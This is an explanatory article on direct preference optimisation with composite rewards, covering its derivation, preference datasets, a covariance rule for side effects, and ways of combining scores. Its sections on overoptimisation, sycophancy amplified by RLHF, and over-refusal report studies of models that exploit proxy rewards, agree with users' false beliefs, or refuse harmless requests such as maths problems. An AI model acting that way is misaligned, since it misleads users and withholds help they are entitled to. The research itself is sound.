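# Direct preference optimisation with composite rewards: balancing safety, quality and other objectives

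## Preference data, direct preference optimisation and several objectives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first uses such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO replaces both steps with one classification loss. Developers typically apply it after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO as the three main parts of current post-training recipes.

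Basic DPO trains a model on a single preference signal. People who deploy a model usually want it to meet several objectives, such as correctness and safety, and these can conflict. For example, a refusal is safe but often useless. Researchers have therefore extended DPO to composite rewards, which combine the scores for several objectives into one. Many of these extensions change the same step in the derivation of the original loss.

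### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (for "win") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "lose"). For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and pick the better summary. The resulting pair records which summary they chose, but not why, and usually not how strongly they preferred it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic let crowdworkers express how strongly they preferred a response, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences and counted all the remaining pairs equally.

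People also disagree about which response is better. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers managed about 63%. A model of such data therefore has to predict probabilities of choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the gap between their rewards:

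$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices only from the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change any predicted choice. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, these rewards are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt. This is not a problem for ranking two answers, but it makes it difficult to set an absolute threshold, such as a level of harm that no response may exceed.

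Anthropic's team checked the sigmoid curve against actual choices. The probabilities predicted by a reward model trained only on helpfulness data closely matched the observed rates, while a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. This small discrepancy suggests that a single score fits choices less well when they are based on two criteria.

### Reward with a leash

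Given a reward, the obvious goal is a model whose responses score as high as possible. RLHF adds a penalty for straying from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and increases as their response probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single style of answer and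 keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, has the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. By the definition of $\pi^*$, this equals the average of $\log(\pi/\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The first part is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The second part does not depend on $\pi$, so the minimum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

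Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards that differ by 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds in favour of the better one rise by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, which gives it a probability of 88%. At $\beta=0.5$ the factor is $e^{0.4}\approx 1.5$, and the probability is 60%. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and $\beta=0.5$ for summarisation.

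### How the normalising constant cancels

The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, since $Z$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. Subtraction removes it. With $h^*(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, what remains is

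$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)]\big)$$

Everything left is computable from two language models. The final step replaces the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. Maximising that probability amounts to minimising its negative logarithm, which is the DPO loss:

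$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,h_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the implicit reward. A model trained with DPO is also a reward model, because comparing its probabilities with the reference model's gives a score for any response. The loss has no separate KL term. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL constraint enters through the reference model inside the ratios.

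Take one pair, partway through training, with $\beta=0.1$ and invented log-probabilities:

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −40 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Rejected | −40 | −43 | 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.5, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the loss would be 0.97, and the next update would push both probabilities the opposite way. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the gap is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.69$. The calculation uses no other information about the two responses, such as whether the preferred one is longer or less safe.

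The size of the update depends on how wrong the model still is. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\text{gap})$. In the example, this weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss also doesn't constrain the overall level of the two log-probabilities. If the trained model's log-probabilities were −44 and −47 instead, both responses would be less likely than under the reference model, but the loss would be the same.

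DPO worked well in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge model (a language model that compares responses), DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, reached 57%.

The equivalence with RLHF is less robust than the derivation suggests, however. The derivation lets $\pi$ be any probability distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) focuses on this problem. It recovers DPO's implicit reward exactly for "tabular" models, which have a free parameter for every response, but needs a more general relation between reward and optimum for other models. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods share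 an optimum only under a certain condition. When that condition fails, a model whose implicit reward gap exceeds the true gap can have a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum. Claims that a multi-objective version of DPO "provably" matches its reinforcement-learning counterpart tend to rest on the same idealised derivation and deserve the same caution.

### More than one label per pair

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a trade-off that a single preference label hides. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B is a complete, well-organised answer. B is more helpful, but A is more harmless. A labeller who has to pick one winner must decide which quality matters more, and different labellers will decide differently, but the label doesn't record their reasons. Dai and colleagues instead had crowdworkers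 rank each pair independently for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The serial-killer pair is a conflict pair because the response that is better on one objective is worse on another. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) defines a conflict pair in terms of rewards, as one where the reward gaps for at least two objectives have opposite signs.

Anthropic had already separated the two criteria differently, by applying them to different conversations. In one dataset, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In another, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The collection is known as HH-RLHF, and its core has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found that under 1% of prompts overlap between the two core subsets, and found no pair whose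 label flips from one to the other. To use HH-RLHF, a method that needs both labels on the same pair must fill in the missing one with a reward model.

Each objective has its own reward, $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and somebody has to decide how much each matters. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expresses this decision as a weight vector $\mathbf{w}=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$ whose entries sum to 1. The composite reward is the weighted sum $w_1r_1+\dots+w_nr_n$, one of several possible combinations, and it replaces $r$ in the KL-regularised objective. The paper's method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), brings this composite into the DPO loss as a margin.

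Suppose that in the serial-killer pair B leads by 2 points on helpfulness and A leads by 4 on harmlessness. With equal weights A wins by 1 point, but B wins once helpfulness carries more than two thirds of the weight. Each weight vector thus defines a different best model. The usual way to compare the results is the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

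Consider three models, with the share of their answers that a judge accepts:

| Model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 60% |
| Q | 65% | 85% |
| R | 60% | 70% |

Q beats R on both scores, so R is not on the front, and nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to use it. Neither P nor Q beats the other on both, so P suits someone who puts a high weight on helpfulness and Q suits someone who puts a high weight on harmlessness. The front also depends on which models are available. If a better training method produced a model at 82% and 86%, P and Q would no longer be on the front. Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish the true front from the empirical front, which a method traces when they train one model per weight vector. They rate one method above another when its empirical front dominates the other's.

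### The datasets that recur

Most experiments on composite objectives draw on a handful of public datasets, and the objectives in these conflict to very different degrees.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the standard source of separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. It contains safety labels for 333,963 question–answer pairs across 14 categories of harm, and 361,903 comparisons ranked separately on the two criteria. Crowdworkers agreed on 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones, so the labels are noisy. Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on a 10,000-pair subset.

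Its successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), provides 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question–answer pairs labelled with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference comparisons. The comparisons include both separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and single labels that trade the two off. On three small Alpaca models, training with separate labels gave win rates over the starting model of 87–88% for helpfulness and 87–94% for harmlessness, against 81–84% and 86–89% with single labels. The two arms also used different training algorithms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labelling. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains on a 10,000-sample version of the dataset, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

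*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 in place of human labellers. It gathers about 64,000 instructions with four responses each, and GPT-4 scores every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. DPO trains on pairs of responses. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common way to create them, which takes the response with the highest overall score as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. This yields 61,100 training pairs but discards the separate scores for the four criteria.

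HelpSteer2 is smaller and more carefully labelled. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had at least three people rate each of two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness ratings correlate strongly with correctness (0.94) but hardly at all with verbosity (0.06).

The Reddit TL;DR data from Stiennon and colleagues contains 123,169 posts with summaries by their original authors, and 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Each pair of summaries has one preference label, so any second objective has to come from another source.

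*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* uses UltraFeedback as its example of compatible objectives, since the qualities it takes from that dataset overlap, and PKU-SafeRLHF as an example with a strong safety signal. Improving every score on UltraFeedback is therefore a fairly easy test, and passing it is weak evidence of how a method would handle the serial-killer question.

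## What training on one reward does to the others

Myopic optimisation means training on one reward while ignoring the effect on other objectives. The term doesn't refer to short time horizons here. A model trained only for quality may become less safe, stay as safe as it was, or become safer. The direction depends on how quality and safety are correlated across the responses the model already gives, and a short calculation makes this exact.

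### The covariance rule

Let $r_1$ be the reward used in training, say quality, and $r_2$ an ignored one, say safety. With $t$ written for $1/\beta$, the best model under the KL-regularised objective is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r_1(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}$$

At $t=0$ this is the reference model. Raising $t$ weakens the KL penalty and moves probability towards responses with a high $r_1$. Since the derivative of $\log Z_t$ is the current average of $r_1$, each log-probability changes at the rate

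$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y\mid x) = r_1(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_1]$$

So a response gains probability if its quality is above the model's current average and loses it otherwise, however safe or unsafe it is. Multiplying by $\pi_t\,r_2$ and summing over all responses gives the effect on safety:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[r_2\,(r_1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_1])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r_1,r_2)$$

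The covariance is positive if better responses also tend to be safer, and negative if they tend to be less safe, in which case safety falls. The covariance of $r_1$ with itself is a variance, which is never negative, so the trained objective can't fall.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to describe how a system drifts when it optimises a stand-in for what people want. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a version for the total change from the reference model. In the notation above it is

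$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_2]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_2] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r_2,\,e^{t\,r_1}\big)}{Z_t(x)}$$

When $t$ is large, the exponential means that a few responses with very high rewards can determine whether the other reward rises or falls, even if the average relationship between the two rewards suggests the opposite.

### Four possible answers to one prompt

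Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, the reference model gives each equally often, and $\beta=1$. The table shows each response's scores and its probability after optimal training on quality alone, on safety alone, and on a sum of the two with each weighted by one half.

| Response | Quality | Safety | Reference | Quality only | Safety only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
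| Detailed but unsafe | 3 | −2 | 25% | 70% | 0.5% | 13% |
| Useful and safe | 2 | 2 | 25% | 26% | 26% | 58% |
| Refusal | −1 | 3 | 25% | 1% | 70% | 21% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 25% | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| *Average quality* | | | 1.00 | 2.59 | −0.17 | 1.33 |
| *Average safety* | | | 0.75 | −0.84 | 2.61 | 1.54 |

The useful and safe answer comes second on both scores, so training on either reward alone doesn't make it the most likely response. Training on the composite reward does, and it also raises both average scores above the reference model's. The unsafe answer still has a 13% chance, because a weighted sum makes unsafe answers less likely without ruling them out.

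Under the reference model, the covariance between quality and safety is −2, so training on quality initially lowers average safety by 2 points per unit of $t$. By $t=1$, the rate has slowed to about 1 point per unit, and average safety has fallen by 1.59 points.

We can also use the rule to work out how much weight safety needs. With a weighted sum, average safety changes at a rate equal to safety's weight times its variance, plus quality's weight times the covariance. Lu and Jiang (2026) use this decomposition in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* to explain how emphasising an easy objective can reverse progress on a harder one. In the example, the variances are 2.5 for quality and 3.7 for safety, and both averages rise at the start of training if safety has between about 35% and 56% of the weight. Average safety falls if its weight is below that range,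 and average quality falls if safety's weight is above it.

Lu and Jiang also point out that the sign can change during training, since the covariance depends on what the model currently produces. For example, with the same scores, a weak reference model might give the poor answer 90% of the time, the useful and safe one 8%, the unsafe one 2%, and never refuse. Training on quality makes this model safer at first, because most of the probability taken from the poor answer goes to the safe one. Average safety rises from 0.12 to a peak of about 0.23 near $t=0.75$, so a check early in training would show improvement. After that, the unsafe answer starts to replace the safe one because it has a higher quality score, and average safety falls to −0.55 by $t=2$.

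### How well the rule predicts real training

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew $N$ responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score and fell on the others. This confirms the idea fairly directly, although the method selects among responses and doesn't train the model.

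*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured how DPO training on general preferences affected refusals of harmful requests. The preferences came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The experiment compared two versions of a model, one that finished pretraining on web text and one that finished on safety-related text. Their refusal rates fell by an average of 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points, respectively, across three safety benchmarks. The drops were smallest on AdvBench, a list of blatantly harmful instructions, at under 2 points. They were largest on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, which pairs them with harmless look-alikes, at 15.5 and 11.7 points, respectively. The covariance rule predicts a drop if voters tend to vote against refusals.

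Lu and Jiang's reinforcement-learning experiments show the rule's limits. They trained a small model on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with a weighted sum of constraint-following, helpfulness and conciseness as the reward. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the composite on 42% of training prompts, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value on a scale of 0 to 1, while constraint-following gained 0.19. On a summarisation task, coverage of the source text had a negative covariance with the composite on only 2% of prompts, but it fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The rule describes one small step from the current model, so it can't be used to predict where thousands of noisy steps will end up.

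Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only about 2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Training on accuracy alone raised this to 53.5%, training on clarity alone raised it to 13.4%, and training on conciseness alone lowered it to 0%. The low scores for clarity and conciseness therefore mostly reflect a failure to teach mathematics, rather than damage to an ability the model already had. Training on all three objectives together reached 35.9%, well short of training on accuracy alone.

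### When the intended objective gets worse too

In the four-response example, quality-only training puts 70% of the probability on the unsafe answer even though the quality scores are correct. Overoptimisation is a separate problem, in which the training signal is an imperfect proxy for what people want and optimising it too hard makes even the intended objective worse. The covariance rule also applies here, with true quality in place of $r_2$, so true quality falls once its covariance with the proxy turns negative. Adding a safety score addresses the neglect of safety but doesn't correct a faulty quality score, and combining imperfect scores still produces an imperfect score.

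*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of overoptimisation. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and measured the gold score while optimising against the proxy. Optimising too far against the proxy lowered the gold score.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. These were DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a quadratic function, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge function. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those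 in the dataset. As KL divergence from the reference model increased, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, most runs peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The decline was greatest for the smallest model and least with IPO.

Poor summaries were hard to predict from the training metrics. Among models of the same size, how accurately a model's implicit reward ranked the recorded pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

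They explain this by noting that preference pairs cover a tiny share of possible responses, and the loss does not constrain the probabilities of the rest. For example, a model might start with three equally likely responses and be trained on two contradictory labels, where one person preferred the first response to the second and another preferred the reverse. The loss is at its minimum whenever the first two responses have equal probability. A model that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does one that puts nearly all the probability on the third response, which nobody has rated. In a toy environment with a single preference pair, all three losses moved probability onto unseen sequences.

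These were small models on one main task, but later work on safety had similar results. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF by how strongly a model associates each response with its prompt. In the even half, this association was similar for the two responses, and in the uneven half it differed a lot. DPO on the uneven half produced larger gaps in implicit reward, which normally counts as a better fit, but the resulting models were less safe. Mistral-7B did 1.28% better on one safety benchmark and 4% better on another when trained on the even half. Those differences are modest, and the even half brought no clear gain in general performance on the second model tested.

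*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model safer with DPO all left it complying with harmful requests. According to the paper, the training margin compares two complete, pre-written texts, while a refusal in practice depends on the first token the model generates by itself. Even when the margin is good, then, the model still needs to be tested by generating responses and scoring them on every objective that matters.

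### Over-refusal

Training for safety alone can be as narrow as training for quality alone. In the four-response example, it put 70% of the probability on the refusal. That may be acceptable if the prompt is dangerous, but not if a useful and safe answer exists. Refusing requests that could be answered safely is called over-refusal.

The covariance rule works prompt by prompt, so it doesn't fully explain how training on one reward affects the others. If a model had a separate parameter for every possible response to every prompt, learning to refuse a request for a weapon would not change how it answers a question about programming, but real networks use the same parameters for both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces how an update on one prompt changes the response to another. The spillover is roughly proportional to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients.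 This similarity stayed high throughout training between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes such as "How to kill a python process". When the researchers mixed 1,000 refusals into 20,000 ordinary examples for supervised fine-tuning, two of their three models learned to refuse over 90% of toxic prompts, but refusals of harmless look-alikes also rose above 20%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found much higher refusal rates. They took harmful training prompts and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Mixing in ordinary harmless examples only lowered the rate to 71%.

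Harmless examples do little to prevent needless refusals unless they resemble the harmful ones. The same model refused 96% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when trained with about 22,000 general instructions in the mix, but only 1% with just 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful training data. Protection fell modestly, with attacks on one benchmark succeeding 8% of the time, up from 1.4%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the rates are approximate, but the drop from 96% to 1% is far too large to be a counting error.

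Both studies used fine-tuning on refusals, not DPO. The evidence on DPO is mixed, and much of the variation seems to come from what the pairs contain. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 69% of harmless test prompts after DPO on safety pairs. Further fine-tuning on harmless data cut this to 32% but also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 62.5% to 36.5%.

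DPO can also reduce over-refusal. Cohere's technical report on *Command A* (2025) calls preference tuning crucial for limiting over-refusal, but less efficient than supervised fine-tuning at making the model safe. Cohere used its preference pairs mainly to reinforce helpfulness and taught refusals through supervised examples. For harmless prompts, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses a helpful answer as the preferred response and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one.

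In an experiment in Hausa, one neglected objective improved while another got worse. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model fine-tuned on safety examples refused every harmful prompt, but also 40.5% of harmless ones. Adding DPO cut refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful one. However, the language of the refusals got worse. Before DPO, 32% of the responses to harmful prompts were of high or medium quality, and afterwards 94–95% of refusals were of low quality. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) likewise found that DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse. There, supervised fine-tuning before DPO gave responses that were both fluent and safe, whereas the Hausa model lost its fluency despite having had that earlier stage.

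### Empathy and safety in a psychotherapy model

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of training on one objective with training on several. The researchers surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years, of whom 124 were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 211 were recruited online. When asked what they valued in therapy, 62.7% put empathy first. Safety was not among the survey options, and the researchers added it to the objectives as a clinical requirement.

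They turned 150 of the survey responses into personas, descriptions of a patient's background and preferences that a language model can role-play. They took 2,379 training questions and 600 test questions from mental health forums on Reddit. Mistral-7B, the model they later trained, wrote five answers to each training question. GPT-5, playing 50 personas per question, ranked the answers separately on each criterion, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. For testing, GPT-5 played 50 new personas and compared the models' answers two at a time, and a majority vote of the personas decided each comparison.

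One model was trained with ordinary DPO on empathy pairs alone. Another was trained with MODPO on the same pairs, with safety added as a margin and empathy and safety weighted equally. The table shows each trained model's average win rate against the other models in the study, which also included the original Mistral model and GPT-4o.

| Training method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
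| MODPO, empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| DPO with one joint loss for both | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate DPO models, parameters merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on empathy only | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Compared with empathy-only DPO, MODPO scored 16 points lower on empathy and about 15 points higher on safety. The joint loss was just as safe but significantly less empathetic.

The 47.8% is the empathy-only model's win rate on safety against a particular set of other models, not the share of its answers that were safe. It doesn't show that empathy training made the model dangerous, because the model did not fall below the original Mistral model on safety. Its training ignored safety, so it missed an improvement that other methods achieved. Under the covariance rule, this probably means that empathy and safety had a weak positive relationship in Mistral's own answers, at least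 as GPT-5 judged them.

A second round of training added more objectives. One model combined safety with five criteria from the survey (empathy, active listening, support for self-motivated change, trust and patient autonomy), another with four of these, and a third with four general principles of good conversation. The five-criteria model had the highest overall preference score, 74.1%, compared with 1.1% for the original model. The safety gain was smaller than in the first round, when MODPO with only empathy and safety won 69.8% of direct safety comparisons with the original model and lost 29.7%. The three new models had average safety win rates of 51.8–53.7%, compared with 46.8% for the original, and the differences were not statistically significant.

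Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training pressure being spread over more objectives. That is plausible, since equal weights would cut safety's share from a half to a fifth or a sixth. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that building safety into the reward prevents a model from improving on patient preferences by becoming less safe. A weighted sum can still rise when safety falls, if the gain on other objectives is large enough.

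Six licensed clinicians compared the five-criteria model with the original on 100 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, but by a smaller margin on safety than on empathy. They often disagreed with each other, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.18 on safety and 0.05 on overall preference. On the safety questions where a majority agreed, GPT-5 matched the majority view 72% of the time, compared with 80% for an individual clinician against the rest. The clinicians never compared MODPO with empathy-only DPO, so the evidence for that comparison comes from GPT-5's judgments, and GPT-5 also produced the labels used to train both models.

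## Ways of combining several scores into one reward

In a weighted sum, a gain on one objective can offset a loss of any size on another. Other formulas limit this, and the choice of formula can change which of two responses gets the higher reward. The table shows three invented answers to one prompt, scored from 0 to 10 for quality and safety.

| Answer | Quality | Safety | Weighted sum (equal weights) | Product | Minimum | Gate (safety at least 3) | Log-sigmoid sum |
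|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 30 | 3 | 10 | −3.07 |
| Cautious | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 32 | 4 | 4 | −2.25 |
| Middling | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 25 | 5 | 5 | −2.63 |

No two formulas put the three answers in the same order.

### What each formula lets one objective buy

The weighted sum, $w_1r_1+w_2r_2$, trades one score for another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, one point of quality makes up for one point of safety, whether the answer is harmless or close to dangerous. The detailed answer gets a higher reward than the cautious one because it scores six points higher on quality and only five points lower on safety.

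In a product, $r_1r_2$, an extra point on one score raises the reward by the value of the other score. An extra point of safety adds 10 to the detailed answer's reward, while an extra point of quality adds only 3. For the cautious answer, safety adds 4 and quality adds 8. Improving the weaker score therefore raises the reward more, and an answer that scores zero on safety gets a reward of zero whatever its quality. Products only work with scores that can't be negative, because two negative scores would give a positive reward (−2 times −3 is 6). Scores from reward models trained on preference pairs have no natural zero, so developers must first map them onto a fixed range such as 0 to 1.

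The minimum, $\min(r_1,r_2)$, gives no credit for a surplus. The middling answer comes first even though it has the lowest total. The Chebyshev form (also spelled Tchebycheff) generalises this by adding weights and targets. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, apply it to a model's average rewards. Leaving out a small constant, the quantity to minimise is the largest weighted shortfall:

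$$\max_i\; \lambda_i\,(z_i - r_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the weight of objective $i$ and $z_i$ is the best score attainable on it. With equal weights and $z_i = 10$ for both objectives, this formula ranks the three answers as the minimum does. One drawback is that an answer scoring 9 for quality and 5 for safety only ties with one scoring 5 for both. A smooth version replaces the maximum with a soft maximum, so that improving the stronger objective still raises the reward slightly. Another drawback is that the best attainable score is usually unknown. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective reinforcement learning, uses a running estimate of it.

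A safety gate pays out the quality score only when safety reaches a threshold $t$:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_1 & \text{if } r_2 \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Higher quality can't raise the reward of an answer below the safety threshold, and extra safety adds nothing to the reward above it, which is why the cautious answer comes last in the table. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 would move the detailed answer from first place to last, so a gate is very sensitive to small scoring errors near the threshold. Gates also work for objectives other than safety. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained image-captioning models and counted the fluency score only if the caption's length was within a set range of a reference caption's.

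### The log-sigmoid transformation

The last column of the table comes from a method by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They pick a reference reward for each objective that represents a good enough response, subtract it from the actual reward, and apply a log-sigmoid before adding:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

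Under the Bradley–Terry model, each sigmoid is the probability that a labeller prefers the response to the reference on that objective. If the judgments on different objectives are independent for a given response, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the log-probability that the response beats the reference on all of them. The formula is therefore the logarithm of a product of probabilities, not of raw scores.

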